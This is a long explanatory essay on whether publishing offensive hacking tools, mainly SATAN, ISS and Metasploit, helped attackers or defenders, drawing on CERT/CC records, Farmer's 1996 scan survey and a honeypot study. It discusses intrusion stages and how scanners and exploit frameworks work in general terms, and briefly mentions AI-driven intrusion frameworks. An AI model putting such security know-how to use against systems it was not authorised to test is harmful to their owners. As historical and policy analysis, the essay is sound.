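# Did Releasing Automated Hacking Tools Shift the Balance Between Attackers and Defenders?

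## What it would mean for a tool to shift the balance

An offensive security tool is software that finds or uses weaknesses in computer systems. Organizations pay testers to run these tools against their own networks, then fix what the testers find. Intruders can run the same software against anyone. Since 1995, programmers have published, sold or leaked many of these tools, which together have automated most of the work of breaking into a computer. By 2026, they included software that lets a language model conduct an intrusion with little human direction. Each release has reopened the same dispute. Critics say the tool gives people a capability they lacked, while supporters answer that competent attackers already had it and that system owners fix only the weaknesses someone can demonstrate to them.

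A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in its setup, that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. Exploit code is a program that uses a particular vulnerability, and a patch is a software update that removes the vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that somebody knows about or uses before the software's maker has a patch. Many other vulnerabilities stay open because the system's owner has not installed a patch that already exists.

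### The stages of an intrusion

An intruder has to find systems worth trying, get into one, move from there to others, and take data. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains the ATT&CK catalogue of attackers' methods, calls these steps reconnaissance, initial access, lateral movement and exfiltration. Its current list has eleven more, such as stealing passwords and hiding from monitoring. Other models divide the sequence differently. *Common cyber attacks* (2016), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes four stages. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* describes seven, in a "kill chain" that Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin drew up at the defense company Lockheed Martin after years of watching intruders.

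Hutchins and colleagues at Lockheed Martin argued that attackers have no inherent advantage, because an intruder must complete every stage of the sequence and a defender can stop the attack by blocking any one of them. They added that intruders have to reuse their tools to keep costs down, and each reuse gives defenders another chance to recognize them. By the same reasoning, a new tool that automates one stage helps an attacker only if that stage was holding the attacker back. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) calls such stages bottlenecks and judges AI models by how much they reduce the cost of getting through them.

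The best-known releases automate different stages of an attack. SATAN, a scanner released in 1995, found systems and known flaws in them. Metasploit, which collects exploit code in one program, automates breaking in, as does the exploit code that researchers publish for single vulnerabilities. Mirai, whose author posted its source code in 2016, searched the internet for devices such as cameras and logged in to them with factory passwords. EternalBlue, exploit code that leaked from the US National Security Agency, let attackers break into Windows computers and spread from one to the next. Mimikatz extracts passwords from a Windows computer's memory, which helps an intruder who is already inside to move around. Cobalt Strike, a commercial product for controlling machines after entry, also helps with this. Fuzzers are used before any intrusion begins, to find unknown vulnerabilities by feeding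 a program malformed input until it crashes. Claude Mythos, an AI model to which Anthropic restricted access, also finds bugs. ARTEX and the other AI hacking frameworks of 2026 combine these stages.

Data theft barely appears in that list. Duque Anton, Fraunholz and Schneider (2020) sorted well-known free tools by attack stage in *Investigating the Ecosystem of Offensive Information Security Tools*. They found the most tools for reconnaissance and little variety for the stages after the initial breach, where intruders often use programs already on the victim's machine. Metasploit was the exception, usable in nine of the 14 phases then in the ATT&CK catalogue.

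### Costs, skills and organizations

The offense-defense balance compares the resources attackers need to reach a goal with those defenders need to stop them. The idea comes from the study of war, where scholars used it to ask when states have an incentive to strike first. It has since acquired several meanings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as the relative advantage between attackers and defenders, while *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) defines it as the comparative investment each side needs to win. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, adds the extent of damage, the power to coerce, and inconvenience, such as having to remember thirty passwords. He doubts that anyone can usefully define a single balance and thinks it more useful to ask which side a new technology helps more. Comparing resources is the most practical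 of these meanings for judging a tool, since tools are meant to save labor.

Political debate about cyberspace has mostly assumed that attackers have the advantage. Rebecca Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, objected that nobody can assess the balance for cyberspace as a whole. She defined it by comparing the value of an operation to the attacker, less its cost, with the value of the defense to the defender, less its cost. Both costs depend mainly on how skillfully an organization manages complicated technology and how complicated its goal is, so the balance depends on the particular adversaries and their aims. Slayton attributed attackers' record of success to poor management by defenders and the simpler goals of offense.

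In the Belfer Center policy brief *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, she illustrated this with a race to find vulnerabilities scattered at random through a system, which attackers want to exploit and defenders want to patch. As the system grows, so does the chance that attackers find some flaw first. But a competent organization can improve its odds because it can check software before using it, has full access to its own machines while attackers see only part of them, and can scan and update continually.

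Slayton's test case was Stuxnet, the US-Israeli program that sabotaged uranium enrichment machinery in Iran. She estimated that the attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars to cause a delay of less than three months, while the defenders probably spent only tens of millions. *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace* (Valeriano, 2017) called the case a likely outlier. Slayton replied in *Author's Response to H-Diplo/ISSF Article Review* (2017) that a case can deserve study because it is influential, and that the difficulty of the estimates was part of her point. Valeriano's objection is relevant to public hacking tools, because Stuxnet was a custom-built state operation and is weak evidence of what a criminal spends to enter an unpatched office server. Slayton's general claim still holds, however, and applies directly to the release of a tool. A free scanner speeds up both attackers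 and defenders, so it helps organizations with staff who run it and install the patches but leaves those without such staff facing faster attackers.

Recent work on AI supports the same conclusion. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) asked seven AI systems to exploit a vulnerability and, as a separate task, to repair it, in five software environments whose flaws had no public solutions. On average, the systems scored higher on repair in two environments and higher on attack in three. The gaps ranged from 0.50 for repair against 0.33 for attack in one environment to 0.08 against 0.60 in another, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two tasks have different criteria for success, so a single gap means little, but the results favored different sides in different environments, which makes it hard to conclude that AI helps one side in general.

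### Four effects a tool can have

People who say that a tool "helps attackers" may mean that it allows more attempts, makes attacks faster, raises the success rate against hard targets, or lowers the skill an attack requires. Here, an attempt is any attack that somebody tried, successful or not, and the success rate is compromises divided by attempts. A hard target is a system that has its patches, a sound configuration and someone watching it. A weak target has a known, fixable flaw, such as a missing patch or a factory password.

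Rodriguez and colleagues measure almost exactly these four things when they test an AI model: the time it takes, its success rate, the expertise its user needs, and how easily it repeats a task across many targets. They also separate "throughput uplift", which is greater speed and scale, from "capability uplift", which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, show how such effects combine. They build the expected yearly harm from four quantities:

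harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

Lower skill requirements raise the number of attackers, scale raises the number of attempts each can make, and better technique raises the chance that an attempt succeeds. These three quantities multiply, so raising any of them can increase harm, but each has a different remedy.

To illustrate the differences with invented numbers, suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts a month against systems picked at random. Attempts succeed half the time against the 3% of systems that are weak and 0.1% of the time against the rest, which are hard to compromise. The attacker can expect 100 × (0.03 × 0.5 + 0.97 × 0.001), or about 1.6 compromises a month. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time, and then two together.

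| Invented scenario | Attempts | Share of weak systems | Success against hard systems | Weak systems compromised | Hard systems compromised | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 100 | 3% | 0.1% | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Tool allows more attempts | 10,000 | 3% | 0.1% | 150 | 10 | 160 |
| Tool beats hard systems more often | 100 | 3% | 2% | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| More attempts, half as many weak systems | 10,000 | 1.5% | 0.1% | 75 | 10 | 85 |
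| More attempts and better against hard systems | 10,000 | 3% | 2% | 150 | 194 | 344 |

The tool that multiplies attempts causes a hundred times as many compromises, but the success rate stays at 1.6%. About 94% of its victims are weak systems, so halving the number of weak systems cuts the total from 160 to about 85. The tool that improves technique adds fewer than two compromises a month, an increase hardly anyone would notice, but more than half of its victims are well-maintained systems. A tool that does both brings the total to 344, and the same reduction in weak systems lowers it only to about 272. Patching therefore protects much better against more attempts than against better technique.

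Speed matters because the share of weak systems falls as defenders install patches. On the day a patch appears, nearly every system that needs it is weak. If 40% of systems were still unpatched when the attacker arrived, the original 100 attempts would yield about 20 compromises, with no change in technique. A tool that lowers the skill required can also increase the number of attackers. Ten newcomers who each do as well as the original attacker would add 16 compromises a month.

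These calculations assume that every target takes the same effort to attack, and they hold the defenders' effort fixed, whereas the scaling model in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* lets both sides invest more. They also treat attempts as independent, but exploit code that fails against a patched system will still fail on the thousandth try.

### What the evidence can record

Placing a real tool in that table requires knowing the number of compromises and the kinds of systems compromised. Most data come from sensors and honeypots (decoy computers set up to receive attacks) run by security companies and researchers, and these mainly count attempts. In the example, a sensor would record a hundredfold increase from the tool that adds attempts but no increase from the tool that beats hard systems.

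Official figures often mix attempted and successful attacks. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* defines "active exploitation" to include attempts that failed because the system was not vulnerable and attacks that worked only on a honeypot, but not scanning. A vulnerability's place in the catalogue is therefore good evidence that someone tried to use it, but not that anyone got in. In Britain, 43% of businesses reported a "breach or attack" within a year in DSIT's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025* (2025), a government survey. That figure includes both companies that lost customer records and companies that fended the attacker off.

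Data on targeted intrusions have the opposite gap. Victims often have reasons to keep a breach quiet, and Slayton notes that successful intruders rarely reveal their earlier failed attempts. She asked an organizer of the National Security Agency's Cyber Defense Exercise, a training contest, how many attempts a successful breach took. The organizers had not collected the figure because splitting an intrusion into separate attempts and logging each one would have distracted the people carrying it out. So the success rate could not be calculated even in an exercise with willing participants.

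The other difficulty is that nobody can observe what would have happened had the tool stayed private. Uplift is the extra harm or success an attacker achieves with a tool compared with the best alternative already available, so measuring it requires an estimate of how the attacker would have fared with that alternative. Murray and colleagues use threat intelligence, past cases and expert review to build such a baseline for attacks without AI. Nine security experts then estimated AI's effect on one type of attack. Their answers varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers and attempts, than for probabilities of success, so they agreed least about AI's effect on the volume of attacks, which is what sensors count most easily.

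Comparing attacks in the months before and after a release does not isolate the effect of the release, because a vulnerability is often announced around the time code for it is published, and attackers may be reacting to the announcement. CISA says that public code can make an attack more likely but does not by itself show that one has happened or will. Comparing vulnerabilities with and without public code has a different problem, because researchers tend to write code for the flaws that matter most, and those would attract attackers anyway.

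### Two readings of the same attacks

On one reading of the record, released tools arm attackers. The NCSC describes how a technique that a capable group built for its own use can become a commodity once others discover it, sometimes within days. It adds that attackers of every skill level commonly try commodity tools first. If this reading is right, a release should bring in people who could not attack before, and compromises should rise above the number older methods already achieved. If the tool improves technique, attackers should also begin to compromise hard targets.

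The rival reading is that tools expose weaknesses attackers were already using. Its supporters argue that defenders cannot fix weaknesses they do not know about. The *Secure and Trustworthy Computing 2.0 Vision Statement* (2023), an American research agenda, argues that offensive research helps people assess risk and greatly speeds up repairs. If this reading is right, investigators should find traces of attacks from before the release, compromises should fall as owners install patches, and the victims should mostly be systems with old, fixable flaws. The NCSC paper also supports this reading, because it attributes the success of commodity tools to organizations that neglect basic precautions.

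The two readings can each be right about different targets and at different times. A release might bring a burst of compromises in its first weeks and leave the same software safer a year later. Much depends on whether defenders can act on what they learn from the release. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) takes up an argument by the legal scholar Peter Swire, who contrasted open software with a minefield. Software flaws are hard to keep secret, and publishing them prompts programmers to fix them. An army that published the location of its mines would learn little from outsiders and would help only the enemy. A camera whose owner will never change the factory password is closer to the minefield.

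## SATAN, the network scanner of 1995

SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks, was a free program that checked computers over a network for about ten well-known weaknesses and gave instructions for fixing them. Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released it on 5 April 1995. Both were already known for defensive software. Farmer had written COPS, which looked for security problems on a Unix machine, and Venema, at Eindhoven University of Technology, had written TCP Wrapper, which restricted and logged connections to a machine's network services. The administrators they wrote SATAN for could fix almost everything it found, so SATAN is a favorable case for the argument that publishing flaws leads people to fix them.

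Dietz (1995), in *Summary*, forwarded Venema's description of the program to a mailing list for administrators of Sun computers. A light scan identified the type of machine, such as a file server. An intermediate scan identified the manufacturer and the available network services, and an advanced scan tested whether important access controls were missing or defective. SATAN's developers left a fourth level, breaking in, unwritten. Typical findings were shared files open to any machine on the internet, password files that strangers could read, and outdated copies of the mail program sendmail. For each finding, SATAN displayed a tutorial on the problem, its possible consequences and the remedy, which might be a corrected setting, a patch or switching the service off.

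### The arguments before the release

SATAN grew out of Farmer and Venema's 1993 paper, *Improving the Security of Your Site by Breaking Into it*. Farmer later summarized its message to Grimes, in *Dan Farmer*, as saying that administrators who are serious about security need to know how people get in and should try breaking into their own systems. Venema said that response teams and handbooks had already described every weakness on SATAN's list, and that intruders had long exploited them. But the information was scattered, and on the eve of the release Brown (1995) reported, in *California biker lets Satan ride out on the Internet*, that in practice only dedicated administrators knew where to find it.

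Venema called the program a "two-edged sword". He and Farmer expected misuse but thought it would add little harm, because intruders had more capable tools. Venema and Farmer had such tools too, but Venema said the project's aim was not to give those away to the world. *Call Me Irresponsible* (Erickson, 1995), published in the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, quoted Farmer as saying, "Unfortunately this is going to cause some serious damage to some people." He thought the release was worth the damage because it would make administrators more diligent.

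Donn Parker, a security consultant at the research institute SRI, was the best-known opponent. He compared the release to handing out "high-powered rocket launchers throughout the world, free of charge" and inviting people to try them on somebody. He expected the internet to end up "completely wrecked in a sea of information anarchy", according to the Pessimists Archive newsletter article *Before MYTHOS, SATAN* (2026). Parker wanted central control over who received the program, much as the US government then controlled encryption software, but he did not want to suppress it. Farmer replied that controlled dissemination of information does not work, and that Parker wanted to keep powerful tools "like magic swords" in the hands of "the computer gods".

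Christopher Klaus partly agreed with Parker, even though he had written a similar program, the Internet Security Scanner (ISS), which had been free since 1993. He thought people were right to complain that SATAN came without controls, but that the press had exaggerated the danger.

By then, control over SATAN's distribution was already failing. Klaus wrote in March that earlier versions had been circulating in the computer underground for a while, and the intruder Kevin Mitnick had taken a copy when he broke into Farmer's system. The authors did practice a limited form of controlled distribution, giving the program to selected experts on 24 February and to selected major sites on 15 March, three weeks before the public release.

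### The release and the first month

Farmer's employer, the computer maker Silicon Graphics, objected shortly before the release. Farmer told Farrow (2014), in *Interview with Dan Farmer*, that a vice president and some lawyers gave him a choice of releasing SATAN only to the company's customers, turning it into a company product, dropping it, or leaving. He left. The Los Angeles Times' *Technology & Telecommunications* column reported on 24 March that the company had fired him, while Farmer described a mutual agreement to part. By early May Sun Microsystems, a former employer, had rehired him on condition that he not use its time or equipment to work on SATAN, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Technology* (1995) column.

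Demand overloaded several sites distributing the program. Time's *The Devil in the Network* reported tens of thousands of copies within two days, while Pessimists Archive gives more than 10,000 in a few weeks. Neither count separates administrators from intruders, or people who ran the program from people who were only curious about it.

No wave of attacks followed. Time reported none by the end of the first week. It quoted Bill Cheswick, a security researcher at Bell Laboratories, who said that "the bad guys already have these tools" and that defenders had more trouble getting them. Four days after the release, Klaus (1995), in *Re: SATAN ATTACKS EVERYWHERE*, joked on a security mailing list that everyone seemed to have survived the hordes. A month after it, Parker conceded to the Los Angeles Times that his predictions had not come true but suggested they still would.

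The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a team at Carnegie Mellon University that the US Defense Department's research agency had set up after the internet worm of 1988, examined a test version of SATAN before its release. CERT/CC (1995) listed the weaknesses SATAN looked for, the existing fix for each, and free tools that could log the probes. It judged that the weaknesses were not new, but that an easy, widely available way to find them raised the threat to sites that had not fixed them. On release day Silicon Graphics, which had just parted with Farmer over the program, issued a list of patches for its own machines, which CIAC (1995), the US Department of Energy's response team, passed on. IBM wrote similar guidance for users of its Unix system. A free program called Courtney detected likely SATAN scans by watching for machines that requested an unusual number of services in a short time.

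Running SATAN could also expose the administrator's own computer. CERT/CC warned on 10 April in *Vulnerability in SATAN* (1995) that an outsider could take full control of a computer while its administrator was running version 1.0 on it. The developers released a corrected version by the next day, but the flaw had already put the scanner's first users at risk for most of a week.

### What CERT/CC recorded

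In July 1995, CERT/CC began publishing regular summaries of the attacks reported to it, so its records cover the months after SATAN's release better than any other source. None of the three summaries from that year lists SATAN among the tools intruders used.

The July summary, CERT/CC's *CERT Summary CS-95:01* (1995), comes closest to implicating SATAN. Staff had seen a large increase in attacks on NFS, a system for sharing files between machines, and many of the attacks succeeded. SATAN checked for three NFS weaknesses, so it could have helped intruders choose targets. But CERT/CC attributed the automation of these attacks to programs that carried them out, which SATAN could not do.

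By September there was clear evidence that a scanner had helped intruders, though it was ISS rather than SATAN. CERT/CC's *CERT Summary CS-95:02* (1995) described intruders who had scanned large blocks of addresses with ISS and used the results to break in, gaining full control of "many systems." In November CERT/CC was still receiving several reports of ISS scans each week, according to its *CERT Summary CS-95:03* (1995). Intruders were also entering Silicon Graphics machines through an account that the company shipped without a password, and ISS had been checking for open accounts of that name since 1993. Reports of attacks through sendmail were arriving daily, but most of those attacks had failed. CERT/CC continued to recommend ISS to administrators and offer copies for download.

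SATAN does not appear in these summaries, which is reasonable evidence that it did not become a leading tool for intruders. Some intruders may still have used it, since the summaries covered only the most common kinds of attack and, as CERT/CC had warned, many Unix services logged too little to reveal a scan.

Yearly incident totals are weak evidence of SATAN's effect. CERT/CC's *CERT Coordination Center Statistics* shows 1,334 reported incidents in 1993, 2,341 in 1994 and 2,412 in 1995, so growth fell from 75% in 1994 to 3% in 1995, the year of SATAN's release. CERT/CC offered other explanations for the slowdown: newer response teams were taking some of the reports, sites were handling repeat incidents themselves, and its own staff had become better at recognizing when several reports belonged to one large incident. The totals also don't measure the scale of attacks, since an incident could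 involve one site or thousands.

Richard Pethia, who managed CERT/CC, told a Senate subcommittee in June 1996 that automated tools allowed even "technically naive" would-be intruders to scan the internet for new machines and particular flaws. He said that successful intruders increased both their numbers and their impact by sharing such tools. He also said that organizations often failed to install patches because the work was too slow or too complicated for their staff.

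### Farmer's survey of 1996

In November and December 1996 Farmer used SATAN to find out how many such targets there were. He had become curious after intruders defaced the websites of the CIA and the Justice Department, and after a company sent him an advertisement for online banking. He reported on about 2,200 machines in *Shall We Dust Moscow?* (Farmer, 1996). Most hosted the websites of banks, credit unions, US federal agencies, newspapers and sex businesses, and he picked the rest at random for comparison.

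He took the websites mainly from the Yahoo web directory and did not ask permission. In the chapter on his sample, titled *lucky ones*, he explained that few owners would have agreed, and that those who did would have been confident in their security or would have rushed to fix their machines first. He ran SATAN at a modest level, added some simple tests based on public warnings, and did not break into any of the sites.

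Farmer sorted the results into two grades. A "red" machine had a known flaw that an intruder could exploit with a few commands or a widely published program. A "yellow" machine had a flaw that could lead to serious damage or help with a break-in, or showed signs of a red-level flaw that he could not confirm without a more intrusive test. The table rounds his figures from *Conclusions and Recommendations*.

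| Type of site | Machines | Red | Yellow | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | 660 | 35.6% | 32.7% | 68.3% |
| Credit unions | 274 | 20.4% | 30.7% | 51.1% |
| US federal sites | 47 | 38.3% | 23.4% | 61.7% |
| Newspapers | 312 | 38.8% | 30.8% | 69.6% |
| Sex sites | 451 | 25.5% | 40.6% | 66.1% |
| All surveyed sites | 1,734 | 31.1% | 33.9% | 64.9% |
| Random comparison group | 469 | 17.3% | 15.8% | 33.1% |

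The prominent sites did about twice as badly as the random ones. Farmer blamed this on the number of jobs they did, since a single machine might serve web pages, handle mail, share files and be somebody's desktop computer. His explanation fits Slayton's argument that the cost of defense rises with the complexity of an organization's goals.

Farmer called his percentages upper limits, presumably because he had not confirmed the yellow results. Venema, who reviewed the data, said in *SATAN uncovers high risk of Web attack* (Garfinkel, 1996) that the percentages were probably conservative, because SATAN recognized only widely known problems. Both can be right, since Farmer may have overcounted the flaws he tested for and missed others. He withheld the site names and raw data, so nobody could check his grading against the machines.

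The survey is only partial evidence that administrators ignored a scanner that had been free for some 20 months. Some of Farmer's tests were not yet in the public release, though in the introduction to *Shall we dust Moscow?* he promises to include them in the next one. Some of the sites may have gone online after April 1995. No comparable survey from before the release exists, so the share of weak machines could have fallen to 65% from a higher figure. Even so, the remedies were public and nearly a third of the prominent sites were open to an intruder with almost no skill, so publishing a scanner had not been enough to get them fixed.

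This could happen even to an attentive administrator. In a reply that Farmer quotes in the survey's *Footnotes*, one administrator had noticed the scan and blocked Farmer's network within ten minutes. The machine had probably come up as vulnerable anyway, because it was running an ancient version of sendmail that was long overdue for replacement.

### Was the release harmless?

Parker's prediction was wrong, but the history of ISS is the best reason to doubt that releasing such tools is harmless. Klaus posted ISS to a public newsgroup on 29 September 1993. *Internet Security Scanner* (Nijssen, 1993), written for the Dutch response team, reported that would-be intruders were scanning networks within hours. CERT/CC issued an advisory in almost the same words it would use about SATAN 18 months later. Two years after the release, it was tracing full compromises to ISS scans. So a free scanner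 had helped intruders, and because one was already available when SATAN came out, the extra help SATAN gave them was bound to be small.

SATAN and ISS both found weaknesses without breaking in, so that limit does not settle the matter either. Breaking in was often quick for the flaws these scanners looked for. Farmer estimated that an intruder needed 10 or 12 seconds to exploit one typical red flaw. The slow part was finding a machine that had it, and a scanner removed that bottleneck.

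Intruders may have preferred ISS for practical reasons. Klaus said that SATAN needed a lot of memory and several other packages, while ISS did not. He had a product to sell, but Brown and Time also noted that SATAN required a Unix machine, which few amateurs owned. A scanner that ran on an ordinary home PC might have caused more trouble in its first month.

The alarm over SATAN may also have helped. Manufacturers and response teams prepared because they expected trouble, and some administrators presumably installed patches for the same reason. Nobody measured how many did, so it is unclear whether the danger never existed or the warnings reduced it.

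Klaus's business is the only test of anything like Parker's proposal. He had turned ISS into a commercial product that would scan only particular networks, and in April 1995 he said he had not heard of any intruders using it. He had a commercial interest in saying so, and intruders had little reason to use a restricted version while the older one was free. Still, CERT/CC kept finding intruders using the free version and never reported any using the restricted one.

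The low stakes of 1995 also limit what the episode can show. A third of the prominent sites were wide open to intruders, but few people yet had a reason to break in. Farmer stressed that breaking into a bank's website would not have let anyone steal money, because the site was little more than an advertisement. He described intruders as "generally benign" so far and feared that this would change once money reached public networks.

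## Metasploit and the first days after a release

SATAN could find a weakness, but its user had to do the breaking in. Metasploit automated that step. H. D. Moore, an American security tester, released it in October 2003 as a free program that held exploit code for several vulnerabilities and could run any of it against a computer the user chose. Four years later, two researchers in France tried to measure how attackers used it by comparing traffic at decoy computers with the release dates of new exploits.

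### Exploit code as interchangeable parts

Before Metasploit, a published exploit was usually a standalone program. Moore told the podcast host Clark that each had its own dependencies, and that changing what it did after breaking in meant rewriting nearly all of it. A few hacking groups had built collections of exploits, but little else existed. In 2003 Moore was on the testing team of a small consulting firm, which relied on a large number of these programs. He recalled in *Metasploit and Money* (Moore, 2010) that the team tried three times to organize them. Most public exploits contained fixed memory addresses that worked only for particular versions of a target, and their authors rarely explained how to adapt them.

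Metasploit separated two jobs that the old programs had mixed. An exploit module takes control of the target, and a payload is the code that then runs there, for instance to let the user type commands. Because both followed a common format, one payload could work with many exploits. Version 2.0 contained 18 exploits and 27 payloads, which could form up to 486 pairs, although some would not have worked. With the old approach, each pair would have needed its own program. Anyone who contributed a new exploit could choose from the existing payloads instead of writing one.

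Each exploit also had to work reliably. Moore's *Metasploit Framework 2.0 Released!* (2004) described many of the 18 exploits as either the only public ones for the flaws they targeted or much more dependable than the alternatives. Experienced exploit writers still dismissed the release as a toy for "script kiddies", novices who run other people's attack programs without understanding them.

Contributors soon supplied more than half of the exploits. The security company Rapid7 bought the project in 2009 and hired full-time developers. Rapid7's *Metasploit Hits 1000 Exploits* (2012) gives the totals used to calculate the weekly rates in the table.

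| Version | Release | Exploits | New exploits per week since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | October 2003 | 11 | |
| 2.0 | April 2004 | 18 | 0.3 |
| 3.0 | March 2007 | 177 | 1.0 |
| 4.0 | August 2011 | 716 | 2.4 |
| 4.5 | December 2012 | 1,000 | 4.0 |

Joshua Corman, then at the internet company Akamai, based "HD Moore's Law" on this growth: the power of a casual attacker grows at the rate of Metasploit. The law fits neglected machines much better than maintained ones. Most exploits stop working once the owner installs the right patch, so a computer left unpatched since 2003 faced almost the whole collection. At the 2012 rate, an owner who installed all available patches every four weeks faced about 16 new exploits between updates, many of them for software the owner did not run. Patching could not stop exploits for flaws that had no patch yet, such as the Java zero-day exploit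 that Metasploit included in 2012 before Java's maker, Oracle, had released a fix.

### Why Moore published it

Moore told Roberts in a 2006 interview, *The mind of HD Moore*, that security research had gone quiet by 2003 because many people who used to publish had taken jobs and companies had started to buy information about flaws and keep it to themselves. He wanted a toolkit that let people write new exploits quickly. He told Sakoda, another podcast host, that software makers wanted to set the rules for disclosing flaws, including a rule against sharing exploits. He published as widely as he could because he thought software makers would not take security seriously otherwise.

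He also rejected the kind of controlled distribution that Donn Parker had wanted for SATAN. "Partial disclosure never works," he told Roberts, citing CERT, which had let some customers buy advance information about vulnerabilities until somebody used it to write an exploit. His example shows that restricted information can leak, but not that restriction never gives defenders more time.

Some attackers already had what Metasploit offered. Ramirez-Silva and Dacier (2007), in *Empirical Study of the Impact of Metasploit-Related Attacks*, quote a survey of security tools which noted that anyone with enough money, honest or not, could already buy a similar product, such as Core Impact or Canvas. Metasploit therefore added little for a criminal group that had money or a member who could write exploits. Attackers and defenders without money or that skill stood to gain most, because Metasploit made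 the capability available to them. A small company, for example, could now test itself with a kind of tool that had been expensive.

Nobody in the dispute had a way to weigh Metasploit's help to attackers against its help to defenders. In TechTarget's *Metasploit Review*, written as the project neared its tenth year, the analyst Pete Lindstrom accepted that an organization could lower its own risk by using Metasploit. But he argued that total risk rose, because attackers could strike before most organizations had time to patch. David Litchfield, a vulnerability researcher, answered that without Metasploit, criminals would still write their own tools and only defenders would lack them. Marcus Ranum, a security executive who had once been sure that Metasploit increased risk, had come to think that the attacks also forced owners to strengthen their systems. He doubted that even days of discussion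 would settle the net effect.

Moore reported about 65,000 downloads of the Metasploit installer in a typical month and more than a million people or machines using the update server in a year, but he could not say which of them were intruders.

### Decoys and the 2007 study

A honeypot is a decoy system with no legitimate users, so almost anything that contacts it is a scan, an attack or a mistake. Some honeypots run real software and let intruders in so that researchers can watch them. Others only imitate a computer's network responses. These are cheaper and safer to run in large numbers, but they contain nothing to break into, so they record only attempted break-ins.

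Ramirez-Silva and Dacier, at the Eurecom institute, wanted to know how much of the traffic reaching decoy computers came from script kiddies. They used almost four years of records from Leurré.com, a project with about 50 sites in 30 countries, each imitating three machines. Since nothing in an attack reveals the skill of the person behind it, they looked for traces of Metasploit, which they took to be the tool script kiddies would choose.

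They first ran every exploit from versions 2.0 to 2.7, with every available payload, against a laboratory copy of a Leurré.com site and recorded about 4,000 attacks. They had to leave out exploits that wait for a victim to connect, such as those aimed at web browsers, because these send nothing to a decoy. They then compared the recordings with the project's database, which sorted attacking machines into some 150,000 groups with nearly identical behavior. A recording matched a group if the attacks in both contacted the same services on the same number of decoys and sent a similar number of packets, the small units of data sent over a network.

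The 132 exploits that remained matched about 19,000 groups. Many of these matches must have been false. Although 49 exploits matched three groups or fewer, one matched 3,287, probably because many unrelated programs contact the same Windows services in similar ways. The researchers therefore used dates to pick out groups whose activity seemed to follow Metasploit's releases. They applied three filters in turn, each to the groups left over from the previous ones.

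| Filter | What the group's activity had to do | Groups kept | Busiest day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original release | Reach its all-time high within five days of the exploit's first publication | 700 | One day after |
| Later versions | Reach its all-time high within five days of a later version of Metasploit | About 1,300 | One day before |
| First appearance | Begin within two days of any release, with no condition on when it peaked | 80 | Just after |

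The two filters that tested for a peak also required a group to be new or to rise well above its usual level. Activity among the 700 groups was concentrated between one day before publication and two days after, then declined. The attacking machines were in 72 countries, with the largest share (21%) in the United States, and they reached decoys all over the world.

Ramirez-Silva and Dacier had expected that if novices were the main users, a few would notice a new exploit and tell others, and its use would decline slowly over days or weeks. Instead, the burst of use lasted only one or two days. They took this as a sign that a small number of determined people watched for releases and probably controlled networks of hijacked machines with which to try each exploit everywhere at once. They did not want exploits kept secret, but they did want contributors to Metasploit to know that their work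 was helping "well organized entities".

### How far the inference holds

The study's evidence for the timing of the burst is partly circular. A group could enter the 700 only if it peaked within five days of a release, so the combined curve was bound to peak near the release. Still, 700 is about five times the number that random timing would produce. If the 19,000 groups had peaked on random days over four years, about 19,000 × 11 ÷ 1,461, or 143, would have peaked inside an 11-day window. Attack traffic comes in waves, which could raise the number expected by chance, and the researchers did not test this by repeating the procedure with made-up release dates. Even so, some of the 700 groups probably were people reacting to new exploits.

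The speed of the decline is better evidence than the date of the peak, because a group that peaked on the first day and tailed off over a month could still have passed the filter. But the filter also affected the decline, because requiring a jump above the usual level favors short spikes over long, even activity.

The first-appearance filter is a partial but weak check. It set no condition on when activity peaked, and its 80 groups still showed a burst just after release. But every group is active on the day it first appears and may be quiet on any later day, so lining groups up by first appearance creates a burst by itself. Coincidence could also account for all 80 groups. About 17,000 groups remained when the researchers applied this filter, and the windows around eight releases covered 40 days. Random starting dates would have put roughly 465 groups in those windows. The lower count of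 80 isn't evidence against a link with Metasploit, because earlier filters had already removed groups that both began and peaked near a release.

It is also hard to infer from the project's data who the users were, because its decoys occupied only about 150 of the internet's roughly four billion addresses. An attacker picking addresses at random would have to try tens of millions, on average, to reach one. A novice who ran Metasploit against a school or an acquaintance would never have appeared in the data. The researchers recognized that they could see only very wide scans, and people who can scan that widely are more likely to be organized. The data are good evidence that such people used new exploits within a day or so, but they provide very little evidence about how many novices did too.

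The number of attacking machines was also small, at no more than about 500 on the busiest day across all releases and filters combined. The two largest bursts each came from one exploit. In the larger, one day before a release, almost 230 machines, mostly in Germany and Spain, used an exploit for a Windows flaw against only two decoy sites. In the other, two days before a release, almost 100 machines, mostly in China, used an exploit for Microsoft's database server.

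Ramirez-Silva and Dacier concluded partly from those two bursts that attackers used some exploits before publication. Moore's own messages suggest that some attacks shortly before a version's official date may have used code that was already public. In June 2004, Moore told subscribers in *Metasploit Framework 2.1* that the new version was already on the website ahead of its official announcement, and invited them to enjoy the "-1 day code". He added that new exploits would go on the site between versions, as they were ready. eWEEK described a command that fetched them automatically. Other attacks may have come from different programs for the same flaw, which the matching method could not tell apart from Metasploit.

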